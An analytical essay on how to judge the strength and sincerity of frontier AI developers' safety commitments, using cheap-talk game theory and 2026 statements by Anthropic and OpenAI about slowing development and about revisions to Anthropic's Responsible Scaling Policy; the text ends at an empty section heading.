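# Reading Commitment from Deliberately Ambiguous Safety Statements by AI Developers

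## What counts as a commitment, and who reads safety statements

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, publish many statements about the dangers they expect from their models, the tests they run, and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Regulators, investors, employees and the public read these statements, and in some places a company can now be fined for not following its own text. Yet the wording often leaves unclear what the company has promised, sometimes on purpose. Two sentences from 30 November 2026 show how much such statements can differ.

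Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong, including the dates, from November to January. The other sentence comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*,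 quotes their comment on this preference: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

Anthropic would break its statement if its engineers started the run in mid-December, and an employee who saw the job on the company's computers could show this by pointing to the essay. An ordinary reader could not see the job, so a statement that can be broken is not always easy to check. It is hard to think of a comparable event for OpenAI's sentence, which ranks two outcomes, sets no date and names no step that OpenAI will take or avoid next year. The nearest thing to a breach would be a superintelligence escaping human control, and by then pointing to the sentence would be of little use.

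A commitment is a statement that names an action its author will take or avoid, so that an observer could later say the author broke it. Anthropic's delay counts under that definition, but the OpenAI sentence does not, even though it contains the word.

Many commitments also have a trigger, the condition that makes the promised action due. In his essay, Amodei says he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promised action is large and clear, but the trigger is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, so an outsider could watch them carry on for years without being able to show that it had been met. The same problem applies to Amodei's warning, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), that the delay could run longer "if we are not satisfied with our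 safety and security progress by January".

### What developers publish

The most important document is the safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. The first ones date to late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. That was when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR a primer on the idea. More companies followed after signing a set of pledges at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change over time, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that have one.

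Frameworks rest largely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. Roughly, a company tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping people with little training make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a level the company set in advance, the company is committed to adding safeguards. It should then release the model or train it further only if it judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had passed a threshold.

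A system card covers a single model. Anthropic publishes one with each release and includes an analysis of some of the model's risks. Because a card mostly reports what the company has already done, it is a natural place to look for evidence that the company followed its framework. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its overall position, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the law should require such reports from every frontier developer.

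Executives also write essays, which are looser. In the essays on Amodei's personal website, a firm promise can appear a few lines away from a hope or a policy proposal. Several rivals sign the same pledges to governments, such as the Seoul pledges and the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2026, so the wording tends towards what all of them can accept.

Developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some are now legally required to do so. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, then amended it to align with California's law, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. Illinois has since passed a similar law. All three require large developers to publish a framework, though the requirement has so far taken effect only in California. Congress has enacted no comprehensive law, but Morrison Foerster's *States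 Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that the state laws let companies meet some duties through equivalent federal standards, if any are adopted. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and, Zhu notes, send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A sentence that was only a public promise in 2023 may therefore carry legal weight now, even if its wording is the same.

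### Four questions that readers run together

Arguments about safety statements often go wrong because one person is asking whether a company meant what it wrote and another is answering whether it did it. There are four separate questions:

1. What do the words mean?
2. How tightly do they bind the company?
3. Does the company mean them?
4. Did the company keep them?

An earlier promise by Anthropic shows how they differ. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and added that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The meaning is fairly clear. Evaluators from an organisation such as METR would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished model. "Employee-like" is somewhat vague,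 since employees differ a lot in what they can see.

Commitment strength is how tightly a statement's wording binds its author, judged from the text alone. Zhu ranks "must", "will", "commit to" and plain present-tense descriptions of practice as strongest, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu counts even a "may" sentence as a weak commitment, which is a broader definition than the one above. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or promise, such as "aim to" or "where appropriate". An escape clause goes further and releases the author in stated circumstances. For instance, OpenAI's current framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Amodei's sentence has no hedge, and "unilaterally" rules out the excuse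 that nobody else has done the same.

The strength of a commitment is a matter of judgement, so researchers who score it should report coder agreement, which is how often independent readers give the same text the same score, corrected for chance. Agreement can be low because the readers were careless or the instructions were bad, but also because the text supports more than one score.

In September, readers could not tell from the text whether Anthropic meant the promise. They could only guess from the company's past conduct and from what it would have to give up to keep the promise. It is easier to judge whether Anthropic kept it. In his November essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is Anthropic's own account, but the evaluators are well placed to contradict it.

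A law can compel a company to keep a promise it never cared about, and a company can fail to do something it sincerely intended. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the wording of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management standards. They noted that they could not tell from published documents alone whether companies carry out their commitments, and that a company with fewer public commitments may still have stronger internal processes.

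### Who reads the statements

Regulators want text that they can compare with a company's conduct. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the arrangement behind California's law, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check the claims. Regulators can fine companies for breaches, up to $1 million per violation in California. The weakness is that companies write most of the rules they must follow, so a company can lower its risk of a breach by promising less.

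Investors are a newer audience for some of these texts, since Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026. They want growth and few surprises, so a promise to hold back a product looks like bad news to them. Disappointed investors can sell, or sue if they think a statement misled them. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have liked the caution, or may have judged that a six-week delay would cost the company little.

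Staff read safety statements to judge whether the company will behave as it told them it would when they joined. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. By his account, a safety statement is partly a recruiting tool. It can also lead people to leave. Employees can resign, speak publicly or report a breach to the authorities. Nolan mentions several prominent safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and a former employee, Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest against the company. Staff also see what happens inside the company, so they are the audience most likely to know whether it kept its word.

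The public mostly wants to hear that somebody will prevent a disaster, and it has the weakest means of responding. People can stop using a product, press their legislators or demonstrate. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

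Writing for all these readers at once makes safety statements less clear. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three companies that offer chatbots. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, while leaving it unclear who answers for a failure. Their analysis is interpretive, and they were looking for how companies use language to hold power. A more sympathetic reader might see some of these passages as ordinary modesty about what one company can do.

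### Ambiguity and vagueness

Strategic ambiguity is wording left open on purpose so that readers who want incompatible things can each accept it. Intent is the hard part to establish, because haste, drafting by committee or honest uncertainty can produce the same sentence.

Unclear wording comes in two forms, which call for different questions. One is ambiguity, where the wording has two or more distinct readings. For example, Altman and Brockman's line about "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" could mean that OpenAI has just taken on the commitment and is inviting others to follow. It could also describe a commitment that the labs should take on together, in which case no lab is bound until they do. The essay as a whole proposes shared standards, which favours the joint reading without excluding the other.

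A vague statement has one reading but no clear boundary. Under its framework, OpenAI assesses whether "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk", a phrase that the Frontier Model Forum quotes alongside similar ones from Amazon and Microsoft. The meaning is clear, but the phrase doesn't specify how much is sufficient or which baseline to compare against. The Forum describes two baselines, a fixed historical one and a "marginal" one that counts only the risk a model adds to what already exists. With a marginal baseline, the boundary can shift whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, and the Forum warns of gradual "risk creep".

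An author can fix an ambiguous statement by choosing one meaning, but fixing a vague one takes a number, a named test or a named judge, and good numbers are scarce for extreme risks from AI. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently components fail, whereas the Forum describes most AI risk estimates as qualitative. Vague wording alone is therefore poor evidence that a company is trying to avoid a commitment.

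### Talk, signals and the price of backing down

Three ideas from economics and political science help readers judge whether a company means what it writes. One is cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, binds no one and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still inform when the speaker and listener want the same thing, because the speaker then has little reason to mislead. But the goals of an AI company and its regulator only partly overlap.

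A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. Amodei's case for the six-week delay is similar. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, he calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rise in the share price complicates this argument, because if investors reward a delay, a company that cared little about safety might announce one too.

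An audience cost is the penalty a speaker faces from observers for backing down from a public commitment. It gives a company a reason to keep a promise it regrets, but only if someone notices the retreat. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. Across eight revisions that came with such an account, a reader could not properly identify 64 percent of the material changes from the account alone, or 30 percent if a mention of the general area counts. No second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu points out that an auditor who has only the current version takes every unannounced change as the new baseline.

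## The 2026 statements on slowing AI development: one message to several audiences

Anthropic's six-week delay came at the end of half a year in which it and OpenAI wrote a good deal about slowing AI development. That period began in June 2026, when the companies published essays four days apart that touched on the subject. Neither company called for a pause, though many readers believed that one or both had. What they did ask for is less clear than their admirers or critics suggested.

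### What the June essays asked for

The earlier essay, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, appeared on 4 June. Its authors are Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, and Jack Clark, a company co-founder. Most of it presents evidence that Anthropic's Claude models are speeding up the company's own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Favaro and Clark argue that this trend could end in full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, which might make it harder for people to keep control. They discuss slowing AI development only in the last few paragraphs.

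They begin there by saying that if there were an effective way to slow the technology and gain time, "we think that would likely be a good thing". They hedge this opinion twice and don't ask anyone to act. They then say that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but an option may never be used.

The next passage is about Anthropic's own conduct and comes closest to a promise. Favaro and Clark write that if systems existed that let developers check whether others around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Even if these conditions were met, "expect" is a hedge, which Zhu's ranking of commitment verbs puts a step below "will".

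The firmest sentence is about something much smaller. Anthropic writes, "In the coming months, we will organize conversations" with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and promises to publish the results. This is a commitment because it names an action and a rough date, but it commits Anthropic only to holding meetings and writing them up.

Favaro and Clark say they attach so many conditions because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. They write that a pause by one company is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it changes who is in front without starting a wider discussion. They also accept that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed way of ending it and someone to settle disputes, but they leave all three open.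 Their reasoning is coherent, but a company that sincerely wanted a coordinated slowdown could have written the same sentences as one that wanted no slowdown and expected that nobody would ever meet the conditions.

OpenAI's essay is vaguer about slowing. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out the company's plans on 8 June. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, write that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, which could include "slowing frontier development when needed". This would be a collective slowdown through a body that does not exist yet, and they do not say who would decide when it is needed. Unlike Favaro and Clark, they describe no circumstances in which their own company would slow down.

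Altman and Pachocki are more specific about going faster. The first of OpenAI's three main goals is to "build an automated AI researcher", and the company believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research. That is hedged too, but it includes a date and a named actor, OpenAI. They do give a safety reason for the goal, saying that researchers will need help from AI to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

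### Who heard a call for a pause

Much of the press presented Anthropic's option as a demand. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) did so in its headline, although its opening sentence was milder and had the company asking laboratories to "consider" braking. The headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), went on to say that the company "urges a global pause on development". Two weeks later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gave the same reading. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) also linked Anthropic to a pause, but as criticism. It came from the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a policy research group that disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI.

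Other outlets were accurate in about the same number of words. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a coordinated mechanism through which developers and governments could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* opened with the line that the leading companies "should be ready to slow down". So a careful reader could understand the original wording correctly, and headline writers were at least partly responsible for the exaggeration.

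The day after OpenAI's essay, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, objected that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had called for a pause or even a slowdown. It accused both companies of being vague on purpose, voicing some concern to people worried about AI and some optimism to investors and enthusiasts, so that each group feels heard and the companies stay free to do what they like. As evidence, it cited a CNN interview in which Clark was asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause. He began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI also observed that both companies write plainly about automating their own research.

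Several readers disputed this. One argued that calling for the option to pause is a clear and reasonable position. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well if developers take sensible precautions would want the ability to stop later as one of those precautions, but would think that stopping today would give up large benefits. Someone who thinks the current path probably ends in extinction will find that position feeble, but the two disagree about the facts, and neither has to be hiding anything. Another reader noted that Clark went on in the CNN interview to talk about easing off the accelerator, and ended an answer about the risks by discussing loss of control. The same reader considered the promise to organise conversations a concrete commitment, if a weak one.

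ControlAI is right about what the essays contain, and readers who relied on the headlines were misinformed. ControlAI's claim about motive is much harder to support. Both companies did leave themselves free to continue developing AI, but Favaro and Clark gave reasons for their conditions that would also apply to a sincere company. The replies show only that Anthropic has a position. Wanting the world to have an option is a policy preference, not a commitment the company could break. Whether that preference helps predict the company's behavior depends on what the company stands to gain by being believed, a problem economists have studied for more than forty years.

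### How much a free message can tell one reader

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a listener does not, and chooses a message that has no direct effect on either one's payoff. The listener then acts on it. The two have similar but not identical interests.

To apply this to a safety statement, suppose that a company's real willingness to slow down is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means it would never slow and 1 means it would do so readily. The company knows its number. A regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants to estimate the number as accurately as possible. The company wants the regulator's estimate to be too high by a small amount, *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the regulator's estimate and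 the estimate that side wants, so large misses matter much more than small ones.

Precise statements cannot work in this setting. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, a company whose true value was 0.40 would announce 0.40 plus *b*. The regulator would learn to subtract *b*, the company would add more, and the numbers would become uninformative. Rough statements can still work. Suppose the company can choose only between a few messages, each covering a range of values, and the regulator's best estimate is the middle of the range. The company can then exaggerate only by moving up to the next message. That may put the regulator's estimate further above the one the company wants than the truthful message would put it below.

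This determines where the ranges begin and end. A company exactly on the line between two messages must be indifferent between them, so the estimate it would like, its own value plus *b*, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. Working that through, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has width *w* and there are *N* messages, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on, and they must fill the whole line from 0 to 1:

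*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

The lowest range needs some width, so *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

Take *b* = 0.05, a small wish to look better. With three messages the expression comes to 0.6, which is allowed, and with four it comes to 1.2, which is not. The company therefore has at most three messages that mean anything. The lowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6) / 3, or about 0.13, and the others follow by adding 0.2 each time:

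| Message | Willingness to slow it covers | Width | Regulator's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middling | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A company at 0.40 shows why no company sends a dishonest message. It wants the regulator to believe 0.45. The middling message leads the regulator to estimate 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, and the strong message leads to an estimate of 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The company sends the middling message, which is the honest one, because that estimate is closer to what it wants.

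The strongest-sounding message is the least precise because more than half of all possible companies send it, from those that would slow down at the first request to those that are slightly less than half willing. The weak message covers a narrow band because a company has little reason to make itself look less willing than it is. A reader can therefore learn more from an unflattering statement than from a flattering one. As the conflict of interest grows, the number of distinct messages falls. Only two are left at *b* = 0.1, and from *b* = 0.25 upwards the company's words carry no information.

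In the model, a vague statement need not be a trick, because the regulator could not believe the company at all if its message were precise. But the model leaves out a lot. Its company is never caught out later, whereas a real company has employees who can talk, and it can be fined under California law. The model company's willingness to slow down is a single number that it knows exactly. Anthropic described a willingness that depends on what its rivals do, and its leaders may not know what they would decide. The regulator knows the size of *b* and never misreads a message, but the June headlines show that real readers do. The biggest gap here is that the model has only one reader, while Anthropic's essay went to everyone at once.

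### What changes when two audiences are listening

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons asked when a speaker will be honest with each of two listeners in private, and when the speaker will be honest with both in public.

Suppose only the company knows whether it would slow down if circumstances called for it. Regulators and investors each decide how to treat the company based on what they believe it would do. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each one is what the company gains when an audience believes the truth about it rather than the opposite.

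| The company's real intention | Regulators | Investors | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would slow | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| It would not slow | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Suppose first that the company speaks to regulators privately. A company that would slow development gains 3 by admitting it, so it does. One that would not slow loses 2 by admitting it, so it also claims that it would. The regulators hear the same thing from both kinds of company and learn nothing. Investors also learn nothing from a private talk, because both kinds of company tell them they will press ahead. The company that would slow says this because it loses 1 if investors find out the truth.

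If the company instead makes a single public statement, a company that would slow development gains 2 overall from telling the truth. One that would not slow gains 1, because lying to please regulators would lose it more with investors than it gained. Both therefore tell the truth, and both audiences can believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Neither audience could get an honest answer alone, but the company answers honestly when both are listening.

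The result depends on how harshly regulators treat a company that admits it won't slow. If the −2 becomes −4, that company's total is −4 + 3 = −1, and it lies in public too. Both kinds of company then publish the same reassuring sentence, and no reader can tell them apart. Regulators who meant to encourage caution end up with less information because they penalised candour too heavily.

The investors' numbers matter just as much, and the events of 2026 cast doubt on the example's assumption that investors dislike slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the November delay. If investors prefer a cautious company, say +1 where the table has −1, and −1 where it has +3, then the company that would not slow loses 3 in total by admitting it, and the public message fails. Both audiences would then reward the same flattering claim. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it fits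 with other accounts of the companies' motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) relates that analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies were using their warnings to seek public favour and shape their own oversight. The article adds that the companies were positioning themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its public offering only days before the June essay.

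Regulators also want different things. State legislators have passed safety laws, while the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Appearing willing to slow down could therefore hurt a company in Washington. An option to pause is easier to defend there than a pause because it leaves the decision for later, and it still offers something to people who want a pause.

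The June sentences look like what both kinds of company would publish once a plain public answer was no longer worth giving, but also like what an honest company would publish if it had not made up its mind. Readers cannot distinguish these cases by the wording, but they might by the company's later behaviour.

### What the companies did next

Both companies had hardened their language by September. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how OpenAI slowed its frontier work in August because of safety concerns. In early September, Pachocki called on the leading labs to pace their development voluntarily and wrote that such slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). In the June essay, he and Altman had mentioned slowing only as something an international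 organisation might one day make possible.

Anthropic's Amodei wrote in September that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, now treating slowing as a necessity rather than an option. He said that he had become convinced over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. "We" could mean Anthropic or the whole industry, but the essay's plan leaned towards the industry. The only step that Anthropic took alone was to admit outside evaluators, and the slowing itself depended on agreements between companies and governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed at the time that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down whenever they liked.

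Anthropic did act alone at the end of November, when Amodei announced the training delay. This went beyond the June essay, in which Favaro and Clark had made a slowdown conditional on rivals stopping too and on Anthropic being able to verify it. Neither had happened. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A reader who had dismissed the June wording as empty would not have predicted the delay.

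In the same essay, though, Amodei wrote that he continued to think that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic had not been calling for a pause in June. "Infeasible" is consistent with the June essay, in which Favaro and Clark had said that the means of checking a pause did not exist. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with it. One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but the pause that Favaro and Clark had in mind would have bound developers in those states too. His other reason, that AI has great benefits, would count against any pause. Perhaps he meant only a pause now, or by one country. In any case, his statement is more believable than one that would have pleased people who want a pause.

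Amodei still includes the option in his proposals for legislation. He wants the government to be able to block the release, or the training and internal use, of a new frontier model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. That is close to what Favaro and Clark had asked for, except that it gives the power to one government. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes how little Amodei now says about international coordination, which had been the whole basis of the June argument. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China.

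### How much the delay cost, and how much it achieved

Whether the delay was a costly signal depends on what Anthropic gave up. Below StanislavKrym's repost of the announcement, a reader called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and have been planning to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay was part of the normal cycle, and a company with no interest in safety could have announced it too. Another reader answered that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would blow the whistle. Whistleblowing is a good protection against a false claim, but a weaker one against a true claim about a delay that required little sacrifice, because an employee would have nothing illegal or obviously dishonest to report. An internal training schedule from before the decision would settle the matter,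 and the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are the outsiders most likely to see one.

Lifland and his colleagues ran the delay through their model of AI progress and found that it postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or around 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay. They think this is a slight underestimate. The figure is so small because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods while the big training run waits.

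The three-day figure measures how much later the danger arrives and doesn't directly measure Anthropic's costs. If the delay lets a competitor reach customers six weeks earlier, Anthropic could lose a lot of money while the world gains three days. But the two are connected, because a company whose research continues can probably make up some of the lost ground. Anthropic's loss is therefore likely to be smaller than "six weeks" suggests.

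Amodei's other measure received less attention but may do more, because it applies to each new model rather than just once. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that each time Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement slightly. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic kept this up through the whole period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

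This measure is worded more loosely, however. Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking its word, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. The period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends as a starting point for a legal requirement. Lifland's group estimates that a rule of that length would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts, so the comparison between measures is more informative than any single number.

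ControlAI had predicted in June that little would change and that the companies would continue at full speed. Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not continue at full speed, but if a slowdown is judged by how much time it buys, ControlAI was arguably close to right. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reasonably concludes from the company's wider record that it sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term detriment and sometimes doesn't. The sacrifices Anthropic has accepted before are a better guide to its next step than how worried its essays sound.

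### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's. It proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about learning and technology, thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His complaint has some force, because a limit is a weak constraint if the people who set it can move it. Faisal explains that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people's own abilities grow, but neither has a unit of measurement or a named judge.

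Even so, the proposal is more definite than the June essay. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They want the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they leave open where the threshold should be and what a developer would have to do to pass. The limits are meant for all the leading developers together. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to its competitors, much the same reason Favaro and Clark gave for their conditions.

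OpenAI does offer evidence that it has made sacrifices for safety. It reports that it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. In September it also said that it would not go public this year while its safety work continued. These are better evidence of its intentions than the proposal is, although an observer would need to know whether OpenAI had other reasons to delay going public. However, OpenAI states in the same November essay that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

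OpenAI can carry out one part of the proposal without anyone else's agreement. It says it decided to publish how its perplexity scores have changed over time. It could also name a score that it will not pass until its models have met a stated monitoring test. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI had broken this commitment, even if no other company signed up.

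## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026: one policy read in two ways

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from any developer. The RSP tied a pause to the state of the company's safeguards, which was a far more specific promise than Amodei's assurance in November 2026 that Anthropic "would stop" if it ceased to believe that safe AI is possible. Anthropic removed the pause promise in February 2026. Some readers of the policy concluded that the company had broken its word, and others that it had revised a document it had always been free to revise.

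### The wording from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. Scaling here means training larger and more capable models. The sentence states an action and the condition that triggers it, without a hedge.

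Other passages loosened the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the versions for the research centre GovAI, describes a narrow clause about competitors, under which Anthropic might relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent. Anthropic could also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The first version described most amendments as likely to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level, so a reader in 2023 had reason to expect changes to the details and not to the promise itself.

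Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but broadened the exception to it. A footnote now said that if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. In that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The earlier exception was for emergencies, whereas this one covered a situation that could easily arise through ordinary competition.

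In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy dropped a promise that few outsiders had noticed. Anthropic had said it would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, so that it would always know in advance what would require it to pause. It now considered this unnecessarily complicated, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, and version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That is a fair argument, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it first had to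 meet it.

None of this changed how Anthropic described the policy as a whole. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the industry. It wrote of these safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that are "not hard commitments."

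Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position has reversed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker protections and adopts the stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, gave different accounts of what the company had just given up. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the old one had bound it to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky, writing the same day in a personal capacity, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic's account matches how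 most people had understood the promise, and Karnofsky's is closer to what the footnotes allowed.

Readers then asked whether the company could still pause if it wanted to. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing" in any circumstances it thinks fit. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification committed Anthropic to nothing. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases the policy doesn't cover. Considering a pause is an action, but no outsider could show that the company had failed to do it. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei announced the training delay.

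### What staff told people it meant

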